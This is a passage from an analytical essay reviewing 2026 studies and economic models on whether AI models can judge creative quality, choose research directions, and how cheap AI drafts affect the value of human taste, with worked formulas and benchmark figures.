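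This baseline changes how to interpret another study from August 2026. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five Persian-speaking graduate students rate 200 short literary texts, often a single sentence, on six qualities. People had written half of the texts and GPT-3.5 the other half. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same texts. On average, their ratings correlated with the students' at about 0.40 for originality, 0.14 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness, defined as the harmony of wording, rhythm, imagery and tone. Letting the models vote or debate didn't help.

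These numbers look dismal until one checks the students. The reliability of the panel's average was only 0.395 for originality and 0.399 for attractiveness, when researchers using Amabile's technique usually want at least 0.7. Reliability rises with the number of judges, according to the formula

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the typical correlation between any two of them. For this panel, *r* comes out at about 0.12 for both qualities, and it would have taken about 18 such students to reach 0.7.

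By the same arithmetic, one student's ratings would have had a correlation of roughly 0.2 with the average of the other four, for both originality and attractiveness. That is a fairer target for the models. They agreed with the panel more than a typical student would have about originality, but less about attractiveness. The comparison is approximate, because the reliability figure counts a student who marks everyone harshly as disagreeing with the rest. But the students were almost equally inconsistent on both qualities, so their inconsistency can't explain why the models did so much worse on attractiveness. The models seem to have a real weakness in judging attractiveness, which is the quality closest to craft taste.

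Their ratings also depended on how the question was worded. When Modarres and colleagues reworded the question about fluency, Claude's new ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with its old ones. For elaboration, a count of the different meaningful words in a text had a correlation of 0.67 with the students' ratings, higher than any of the more complex judging schemes.

A baseline of human agreement can easily be too generous to AI. Averaging several people's ratings removes many of their individual quirks, so a model may agree with the average more closely than the people agree with one another. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) gives this as the likely reason its AI judge did so on measures of variety. On measures of quality, where the human raters had a stronger consensus, the judge agreed with that consensus slightly less than the raters agreed with one another.

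### Do models share a taste?

People's disagreements about art are useful to a publisher, because a manuscript that one editor rejects may delight the next. AI judges are less likely to offer that second chance if their tastes are alike. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how alike those tastes are in October, using the work of 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared 373 songs, and 28 versions of vision models compared 278 music videos with the sound off. Each comparison was between two works by the same group, and each model made it five times in each order, which reduced any advantage from coming first.

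The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the judges produce the same ranking. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs, depending on the group, and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos. W tends to be higher when there are fewer judges, and the songs had fewer, so the gap is wider than it looks. The average correlation between pairs of judges is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where *m* is the number of judges, which gives −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and 0.45 to 0.76 for videos.

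The models' rankings of songs had little in common. One ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second out of 30, and two others ranked it last. If a record company let a model pick its next single, the choice would depend largely on which model it used. Most of the models ranked videos similarly, partly because many of the 28 were different sizes or settings of the same few models.

This agreement doesn't show that the models are right, since the study had no human judges. But it suggests that AI may make creative work more alike through how it selects work as well as how it produces it. If ten studios each made forty varied videos and had similar models pick the best one, the ten winners might still be fairly similar.

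### Popularity and quality

A common objection is that counting choices measures popularity, and popular work isn't always good. Wu and colleagues warn that clicks and shares can reward outrage or the speed at which a joke spreads. The K-pop study provides slight evidence that popularity and quality are related. For the three groups Wang and colleagues checked, the videos the models preferred tended to have more YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, but only the first was statistically significant. The instructions asked the models to judge visual quality and gave no viewing figures. The correlation may exist because expensive videos look better and also get more promotion.

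Bradley–Terry works with anybody's choices, however, so a developer can decide whose to use. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) tested its story judge against 500 pairs that expert screenwriters had compared. For the *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,000 expert examples, which brought its performance close to that of a model more than ten times its size. In *UniCreative* (2026), a judge trained specifically for creative writing matched the recorded preferences 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

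This answers the objection about popularity but not Bourdieu's question of who counts as an expert. How that is decided can affect many pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores pictures for beauty, and finds several biases in its scores. About 1.2 billion images in one large collection score at least 4.5, and about 625,000 score at least 6.5. Researchers often use the smaller set to fine-tune image generators, so these biases can pass into the pictures the generators make.

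A publisher who sells to general readers would do better with an AI judge trained on those readers' choices than with one trained on the choices of creative-writing graduates, even if those experts disliked its picks.

### Yesterday's choices

Taste also changes. A model trained on past choices will recommend what people liked at the time, but a cover that looked fresh two years ago may look tired once other publishers have copied it.

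Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, found that telling models a product was fashionable barely changed how creative they rated it. The researchers had 1,195 people and six small or older models rate the creativity of 15 Kickstarter products. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about the product's place in the market. A sentence saying that the product was fashionable raised people's ratings by 0.33 points and the models' by 0.01. A sentence about a prestigious brand raised people's ratings by 0.29 points and the models' by 0.01.

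This makes it harder to predict what will sell, but it could help an unknown writer whose manuscript is judged alongside a celebrity's. Hume wanted critics to judge without prejudice, and on this evidence the models came closer to that than the people did. Lyu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might give less weight to an applicant's status when judging research proposals.

Defenders of AI taste could answer that developers can keep collecting new choices. If 2,000 expert examples are enough to improve a model noticeably, a fashion company could afford a new set every season. Human critics learn from the past too, and many fall behind. A user can also ask something more specific than which work is more creative, such as which poster would suit the style of the early 2000s. Wu and colleagues wrote some questions of this kind for their benchmark but haven't yet tested any model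 on them, so their work doesn't show how well a model can switch between the standards of different periods.

New data shortens the delay but can't remove it, because people can compare two posters only after somebody has designed them. Whoever commissions the first poster in a new style has to choose before there are any results to learn from.

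## Can AI choose a direction worth pursuing?

An editor can read a manuscript before accepting it, but someone who commissions a book, starts a company or begins a three-year experiment has only an idea to judge, and needs vision as well as taste. Vision is hard to test in the arts, because a publisher who turns down a proposal rarely finds out how the book would have sold. In research and engineering, people can sometimes try both options and see which one worked, so most of the evidence comes from those fields.

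### Late and rare feedback

Training with verifiable rewards works because tests can show immediately whether a model's code passes. No test can determine which of two diseases a laboratory should study, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. The essay *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* adds that the internet offers little training data on such choices, because people publish the projects they carried out but seldom the ones they turned down or why.

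Rare feedback also carries little information. Suppose a research director picks the better of two directions 60 per cent of the time. To tell her apart from someone who tosses a coin, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing her skill, an observer would have to see

n = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

decisions. If she makes ten a year, that would take more than 19 years. The calculation also assumes that somebody tries every option she rejects, which almost never happens.

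People learn from the same scarce feedback. Five hits aren't enough to tell whether a record producer has vision or was lucky. Models have trouble learning to choose directions, but that doesn't mean people are good at it.

Researchers have looked for decisions where somebody tried both options. They have also used substitutes for success that are available sooner, such as citations and expert opinion.

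### 502 forks

Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, running commands and reading the results as they go. Developers often have them attempt the same task several times, and *The Tasteful Agent* turns these attempts into test questions. When two attempts follow equivalent paths and then diverge, the records show which direction worked. The researchers hid everything after the point of divergence and asked another model to choose between the two directions. They took more questions from single attempts in which an agent went one way, ran into an error and recovered by going another.

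In one question, an agent had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding table, the set of numbers that represents each token. The damage had raised the model's error score from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent had noticed that the numbers in the table were much smaller than those in a healthy reference model. It could search for the right factor to scale them back up, or retrain the table from its damaged state. The evidence so far favored scaling, but scaling lowered the error only to 10.15 at best, while retraining lowered it to 7.38.

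Good decisions sometimes turn out badly, so the researchers kept only forks where the outcome seemed to follow from the choice. They also dropped questions that all four AI judges could answer from the wording alone. This left 502 of 4,657 possible forks, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research.

Fourteen models answered every question twice, with the options in a different order each time, and got credit only if they were right both times. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 59.7 per cent. That is better than chance, but by less than it appears when compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions, so a fairer comparison is with picking a direction at random and sticking to it in both orders, which would score 50 per cent. Of Sol's 448 consistent answers, 292 were right, or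 65 per cent.

The researchers also had a model estimate how far ahead the deciding evidence lay.

| Where the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly visible before the fork | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| In hints before the fork | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| In the next observation | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| After further work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

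Sol was right about four times in five when the decisive fact was already available, a task that takes careful reading more than vision. The last row comes closest to testing vision, and Sol did badly on it. If its answers in that row were as consistent as its answers overall, it chose the losing direction in both orders about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing.

One likely reason is that about two-thirds of the benchmark's questions come from attempts in which an agent had already taken the wrong direction. All the engineering attempts came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents, and similar models may make the same mistakes. An architect tested only on decisions that had fooled her colleagues would probably do badly too, and her score would be a poor measure of her everyday work.

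Extra reasoning made almost no difference. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the forks where the evidence came latest, and they also got those wrong most often. If nothing visible at a fork favours either direction, more reasoning won't help, and an experienced engineer might do no better.

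The researchers asked two reviewers to choose a direction for 100 of the same questions before seeing what happened, but the paper doesn't report how often they were right. Once the reviewers had read about the outcomes, 170 of their 172 clear judgments agreed with the benchmark's answers. This is good evidence that the answers are correct, but it doesn't show how well people choose without knowing the outcomes, so we can't compare them with Sol. The study shows that AI chooses directions unreliably, but it doesn't show whether people choose them better.

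The results do support treating the ability to make things and the ability to choose a direction as separate. Across 11 models, scores on the forks, which test choosing directions, had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth at fixing software but second at choosing directions. This evidence is only suggestive, because with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89.

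### Learning from hindsight

The researchers then tried to train the ability they had measured. They gave one copy of the model Qwen3.6-27B each question with the right answer and had it write out its reasoning. A second copy, which didn't see the answer, learned to reproduce that reasoning. They wanted the model to learn how to weigh a decision instead of memorising which option won.

It worked fairly well. The model's accuracy on engineering questions from tasks it had not trained on rose from 30.0 to 47.9 per cent, slightly above Claude Opus 5's 46.7. The model had also memorised a good deal. When the researchers scored each order separately, it was right 92.9 per cent of the time on its training questions but only 62.4 per cent on the new ones.

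Better choices also seemed to lead to better work. Another copy of Qwen attempted 41 programming tasks and completed 14.6 per cent of them without advice, 33.7 per cent with the trained model's advice and 39.0 per cent with perfect advice. But the researchers had found the decisions in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so an agent given advice knew about those decisions in advance. The researchers also didn't test randomly chosen advice, so part of the gain may have come from simply describing the options. The trained model didn't have to notice that it was facing a decision or think of a direction that nobody had proposed. Vision often consists of doing these things, as when the publisher asks for a fifth cover that nobody has drawn.

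Still, the experiment is evidence that machines can learn to choose directions even when no rule gives the answer. They can learn from the results, as long as somebody has tried both options. Agents can do that easily in software. A publisher can't go back and release the same novel a different way, although an online shop can show different covers to different customers.

Choosing a direction is much easier when rules supply the answer. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote explicit rules for ten kinds of research decision, such as whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a project. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained on cases that followed the rules, got 89.4 per cent of new cases right. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no such training, got 36.4 per cent. The smaller model had learned to apply rules, which isn't taste, and its score assumes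 that those rules are right.

### Citations as a reward

In most fields, nobody tries both options or has written the rules. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million scientific papers published up to 2024. Each pair matched two papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations. A model read the titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasoned step by step and guessed which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

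The training compares several attempts at the same pair. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its score is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model judges a pair eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the reasoning behind the right attempts more likely and the rest less likely. Developers use the same method to train models on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method works for this open-ended question because citations provide an answer to check against.

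After this training, the share of test pairs for which a 30-billion-parameter model chose correctly in both orders rose from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. On papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended, it rose from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without this training, so large general models seem to have picked up much of the same ability already.

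Researchers cite papers because a method is convenient, a topic is fashionable or everyone else cites them, so a model trained on citations may have learned only what is popular. To test this, Tong and colleagues had the model predict which of two papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had received higher scores from reviewers. Training on citations alone raised its accuracy from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent. The gains were still between 8 and 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor or dealt with similar topics.

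These tests make it unlikely that the model was just recognising famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. In another test, however, the trained model was nearly as good at predicting which papers got more attention online, where its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 86.3 per cent. A model that predicts citations, reviewers' scores and online attention about equally well may have learned what people in a field find appealing. That is a useful kind of taste, but it isn't the same as knowing which ideas are true or will matter in thirty years. Some influential papers receive few citations at first, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and these take the most vision to back.

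The test also used finished papers, so the model was predicting how people would receive work whose abstract usually reported the findings. A funding committee has to decide before there are any findings.

A commercial publisher, who cares about popularity anyway, could train a model in the same way on old book proposals and their sales. The model would probably help her with ordinary books but mislead her about books that create a new readership, because their sales would depend on readers who didn't yet know they wanted them.

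### Ideas that look good on paper

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose research ideas. It wrote several proposals for each starting paper, and the citation judge compared every pair. Each proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three large models compared the trained model's ideas with those of its untrained version, and preferred the trained model's 81.5 per cent of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the result may show only that one model learned to write proposals that other models rate above alternatives.

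In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. In their follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent more than a hundred hours carrying out an assigned idea. Once reviewers saw the results, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The model was from 2024, but the study is rare in checking ideas against results. It suggests that people were then better at proposing directions that hold up when tested, and that experts are poor at predicting this from proposals alone.

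That second finding affects how much weight to give *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Two researchers initially preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion raised agreement only for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, where it reached 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time.

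The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on long practical tasks, scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The ranking of the models therefore means little, but the gap between all of them and the researchers is probably real.

It is less clear what the researchers were better at. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. No one ran the projects, so the 77 per cent measures agreement with colleagues from the same small community. Someone who knows which techniques are in favour there could score well without being able to tell which projects would succeed. Agreement is the right thing to measure if a funder wants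 a model to stand in for those researchers, but the test doesn't measure whether projects succeed, which matters most to a funder that wants better ones.

Some of the models' errors look fairly easy to correct. They gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Unlike the models that faced the forks, Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48 per cent at the lowest setting to 60 per cent at the highest. This may be because careful reading can reveal a proposal's weaknesses, whereas the evidence that would settle a hard fork doesn't exist yet. The explanation is tentative, because no other model improved consistently.

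### Seven physicists, seven tastes

A test that averages researchers' opinions treats their differences as noise, but a field may need those differences. If everyone backs the same approach to a problem and it fails, nobody will have been working on an alternative.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the tastes of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Their system rated each proposal on six qualities, including novelty, depth and how widely the idea would apply. It started with weights meant to reflect how researchers in general value those qualities, then adjusted them for each person using 15 of their choices. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same pairs of proposals, which a single ranking can't reproduce.

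The adjustment improved the score very little. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to choices a researcher felt sure about, the general view scored 0.680 and the personal versions 0.693. With only 70 test choices, that difference is roughly one choice. The system did much better than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.479 after simply reading the 15 examples, but nearly all of that advantage came from the general view. A model can evidently learn what a group of physicists tends to like, but it is still unknown whether it can learn the individual taste that makes a particular physicist's judgment valuable.

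### Setting directions at work

In benchmarks, a model chooses between two options. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent when graded by the standards the group applies to people. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

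On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Reusing ideas is a weakness of vision, and missing the main finding is a weakness of editorial taste. A user can get around the reliance on first attempts by asking for twenty, but only if someone can tell which is best. The models' preference for their own work suggests that they couldn't be trusted to choose. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test of innovation.

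AI companies have made more progress in automating the work that follows a decision than in automating the decision itself. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. In a November report under the same title, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

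That division of labour fits the claim that vision will remain human, but it is weak evidence for it. A company might have people choose the direction because its models choose badly, or because it wants to keep control. OpenAI says it aims to build a researcher that works under human supervision, and it would presumably want that supervision even if the researcher had excellent judgment.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The contrast between the year's mathematical proofs and the scores on research proposals supports them. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern less well. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that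 serves models to users, even though code is usually relatively easy to check. Open-ended tasks can also become checkable. Choosing between two papers was open-ended until Tong and colleagues used citation counts to score the choice. When developers find a decent substitute for the outcome they care about, they can train models on it, and the models improve at whatever it measures.

### Choosing the problems

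The difference between finding an answer and deciding what to ask is clearest in mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, by Terence Tao and colleagues. The signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

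A problem's fame and difficulty used to be a good sign that solving it would teach mathematicians something. A problem that had defeated everyone for a century usually needed new ideas, and the person who solved it had to understand those ideas and could explain them. A machine can produce a proof that people struggle to learn from, as happened two months later with the barely readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If fame and difficulty no longer indicate that a solution will teach anybody anything, mathematicians will have to choose problems more directly for what they hope to learn, which makes the choice both more important and harder.

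People may not always be the ones who choose which directions to pursue. In mathematics, part of that choice is predicting which questions will lead to ideas that other mathematicians can use. The history of mathematics offers many examples to learn from, and when Tong and colleagues broke down their results by field, their trained model was most accurate in mathematics, at 89.7 per cent. Those were finished papers, so the result doesn't show that a model could have picked the questions. But nothing in the evidence so far suggests that AI will never be able to make this kind of prediction.

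The other part is deciding that understanding is the goal. Someone could prefer a true theorem that nobody understands, for instance because it makes software safe to use. Choosing between those aims is judgement in the economists' sense, so a more accurate model wouldn't settle it. The publisher who wants all her novels to look like old hotel stationery makes the same kind of choice. A model might correctly predict that the covers will lose her money, and she might go ahead anyway because those are the books she wants to make.

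People could let a machine decide what they work on, but they wouldn't have to just because it forecasts better than they do. In that limited sense, choosing what to work on can remain a human role for as long as people want it. This role is smaller than the one most people have in mind when they say that AI lacks vision, since much of what they admire in a visionary is having been right about what would happen.

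## Does human taste become more valuable when making things is cheap?

People could keep the role of choosing what to make and still earn little from it. The hope that it will pay well rests on basic economics. When something gets cheaper, people want more of what they use with it and less of what it replaces. Cheaper flights, for example, raise demand for hotels and lower demand for overnight trains. If AI makes drafts almost free, human taste will become more valuable if people still have to supply it to make use of the drafts, and less valuable if AI supplies it too.

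### Creativity as a safe haven

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. They expected creative work to be safe, and put art directors, architects and journalists at low risk. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they accepted that AI could recombine existing styles into music, film or interior design that sells. They still doubted that it would produce breakthroughs, because nobody can say what to optimise for when the goal is something entirely new. As an example, they asked what prompt Marcel Duchamp would have written to get *Fountain*, the urinal he presented as art.

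The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* raises the possibility that creative professionals could face more competition and lower wages as content becomes easier to make. Even a job that machines can't do alone can pay less if they let more people do it. For example, an accountant with a good eye who can't draw can now offer to design book covers.

### Forecasts and what they are worth

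In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treated machine learning as a fall in the price of prediction and asked how this affects the value of judgement. In their model, someone chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and must think through what the risky one would be worth in each situation.

Suppose our publisher can keep her house style or try a daring cover, which is equally likely to win new readers or drive away loyal ones. After some thought, she values the first outcome at £3,000 and the second at minus £4,000. Without a forecast, the daring cover is worth minus £500 on average, so she keeps the house style and gains nothing from having worked out these values. She would also keep the house style if she had a perfect forecast but no idea what either outcome was worth to her. With both the forecast and the values, she uses the daring cover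 only when it will win new readers, which is half the time, and gains £1,500 per book on average.

Cheap forecasts therefore make it worthwhile for her to judge the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues found that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". If working out the payoffs took £2,000 of her time, she wouldn't do it, and the forecast would be wasted.

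This result is weaker evidence for the value of taste than it seems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people use "judgement" to mean both setting preferences and being good at evaluating output. The economists' result concerns the first. An art director who picks the cover that readers will like best is mostly doing the second, and much of that is prediction. If AI makes that kind of prediction easy, it competes with her. The extra value goes to whoever decides what the publisher wants, and that person doesn't need to be good at judging covers.

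### Spotting the next improvement

A later model comes closer to creative work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, imagine a worker who improves something step by step, as an editor improves a manuscript. The worker has some skill at carrying out changes, which they call implementation skill. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be better, and payoff judgement is the ability to get value from a change once it has worked. In the simplest version, if γ is the chance of spotting another improvement in each round and M is the net gain from each one, the whole process is worth

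V = γM / (1 − γ)

An editor with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and an editor with a γ of 0.8 makes four. If each improvement is worth £100, the better editor adds £300 more than the other. A tool that doubles the worth of each improvement increases that difference to £600.

Implementation skill loses value in this model because the tool does the same job. Payoff judgement usually gains value, but not always, since people with a good tool put in less effort and may succeed less often. Differences in pay can therefore shrink at first, as the tool helps people who carry out changes badly. They can grow later, as it multiplies the advantage of people who spot changes well.

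This argument depends on the tool not changing γ, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A chatbot that reads a manuscript and lists twenty possible improvements does change it. If the chatbot raises the weaker editor's γ to 0.8 and doesn't change the stronger editor's, the difference between them disappears.

They also conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because automation requires someone to set the judgement in advance, and a person with a better tool is harder to beat. But they assume that automated judgement can at best equal a person's, and that only the person's tool improves. In practice, a new language model would probably improve both the tool and the automated system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) rejects the premise, arguing that AI systems are taking over the judgement that such economic models reserve for people, and that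 the scarce resource will be the capacity to verify what these systems do.

### Bottlenecks

Another argument for taste needs no special theory of judgement. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one task done badly spoils the whole. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the time she saves on the others.

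This effect can be strong. Suppose a designer has eight hours to make a cover and spends half of them finding the idea and half drawing it. If the quality of each task is the share of the eight hours she spends on it, and the cover's score is the two qualities multiplied together, the cover scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine does the drawing at the same quality of 0.5 and she spends all eight hours on the idea, the score doubles to 0.5. Even a machine that drew worse than she did, at 0.3, would raise the score slightly, to 0.3.

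Her work on the idea is now the bottleneck, so every improvement in it counts for more and her income can rise. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, make a similar argument about automation in general, that it displaces labour on some tasks but raises the returns to skill on those that remain.

A bottleneck task pays well only while few people can do it. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) links bottlenecks to tasks that few workers do. If every illustrator who loses commissions becomes an art director, many people will be available to choose covers, and that work will no longer pay well.

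Firms may also automate the bottleneck when a person would do it better. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can carry out in a row as a chain. They find that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever is relatively best at it can then fail. Choosing a cover, for example, often falls between drawing the drafts and preparing the files. A publisher who needs forty advertisements by lunchtime may let the software choose, because getting a person's opinion would take more time than the opinion was worth.

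### A famous result that nobody should rely on

There is some evidence that AI helps people with good judgement more than others. Agrawal and colleagues discuss an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved their credibility, rhetoric and refutation. The tool may have replaced the skill of putting an argument into words and made knowing which argument to make more valuable, but the experiment didn't measure those abilities separately. Agrawal and colleagues also cite research by Tranchero, in which data-driven predictions did more for innovation at companies with deeper knowledge of their field.

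The best-known evidence was much more dramatic. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025), the paper claimed that teams with AI produced 44 per cent more new materials, 39 per cent more patents and 17 per cent more product innovations. It also reported that the best scientists gained most, because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions deserved testing. People widely cited it as proof that AI makes expert judgement more valuable.

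On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanked in a footnote, had reported their concerns to the university and said that nobody should rely on the findings. Autor had earlier championed the work, according to The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn but, citing privacy law, did not disclose the outcome of its review.

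The disavowal removes the only large study of a real research laboratory that seemed to show how judgement adds value alongside AI, and evidence from a debating competition is a poor replacement. It doesn't show that judgement has no value alongside AI.

### Picking the best of a hundred drafts

Some arithmetic can show when a good eye would be worth more. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from data. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation *s*. Someone looks at *n* drafts and picks the one that makes the best impression. Let *r* be the correlation between that person's impressions and the drafts' real quality, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect taste. Compared with taking a draft at random, the expected gain is

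gain = r × s × m

where *m* is how far the best of *n* impressions lies above the average, in standard deviations. The gain is smaller than *m* × *s* because part of any strong impression is a mistake, and *r* is the share that survives.

| Drafts | m | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.8 | Value of the better eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77s | 1.23s | 0.46s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25s | 2.01s | 0.75s |
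| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62s | 2.59s | 0.97s |

The simplest argument that taste becomes more valuable when designers can produce more options is correct, though incomplete. A good eye for choosing among finished covers made no difference when a designer could draw only one, but with a hundred to choose from, it improves the chosen cover by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If one standard deviation is worth £500 in sales, that comes to about £375 per book.

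But the last column compares a good eye with a mediocre one, whereas the publisher's alternative to the art director is an AI judge. She adds the difference between her *r* and the AI's, multiplied by *s* and *m*. If her *r* is 0.8 and the AI's is 0.5, she adds 0.75*s* on a hundred drafts. If the AI reaches 0.7, she adds 0.25*s*. Once it reaches 0.8, she adds nothing, however many drafts there are. Existing AI judges do badly on many close choices, so the gap may still be wide, but it depends on the task, and cheaper drafts don't preserve it.

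Time matters as well. If the art director has an hour, she can give ten covers six minutes each or a hundred covers 36 seconds each. Suppose her *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when she hurries. She gains 1.23*s* from the ten and 1.25*s* from the hundred, so the extra ninety covers add almost nothing. An AI judge with an *r* of 0.5 could inspect a thousand covers in that hour and gain 1.62*s*, more than the 1.54*s* that a person with perfect taste would gain from seeing only ten.

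*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) describes the same pressure on work that has to be checked. In one example, software can check a fifth of the output and staff have time to check half of the rest, so 60 per cent gets checked. If AI doubles the output and the number of staff stays the same, the share falls to 40 per cent. In the short run, this raises the value of people who can check work, but it also gives firms a strong reason to find cheaper ways to check it.

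The obvious arrangement is to combine the two. If an AI judge with an *r* of 0.5 shortlists ten of the hundred covers and the art director chooses among them with an *r* of 0.8, the gain is about 1.9*s*, provided their mistakes are unrelated. That is nearly as good as having her study all hundred carefully. Her judgment is still valuable, but she spends only a tenth as long on each choice.

More AI judges are unlikely to replace her, because their errors aren't independent. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, judging together, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Nine judges with an *r* of 0.5 and independent errors would together reach about 0.87, which is better than she does, but two would reach only about 0.63.

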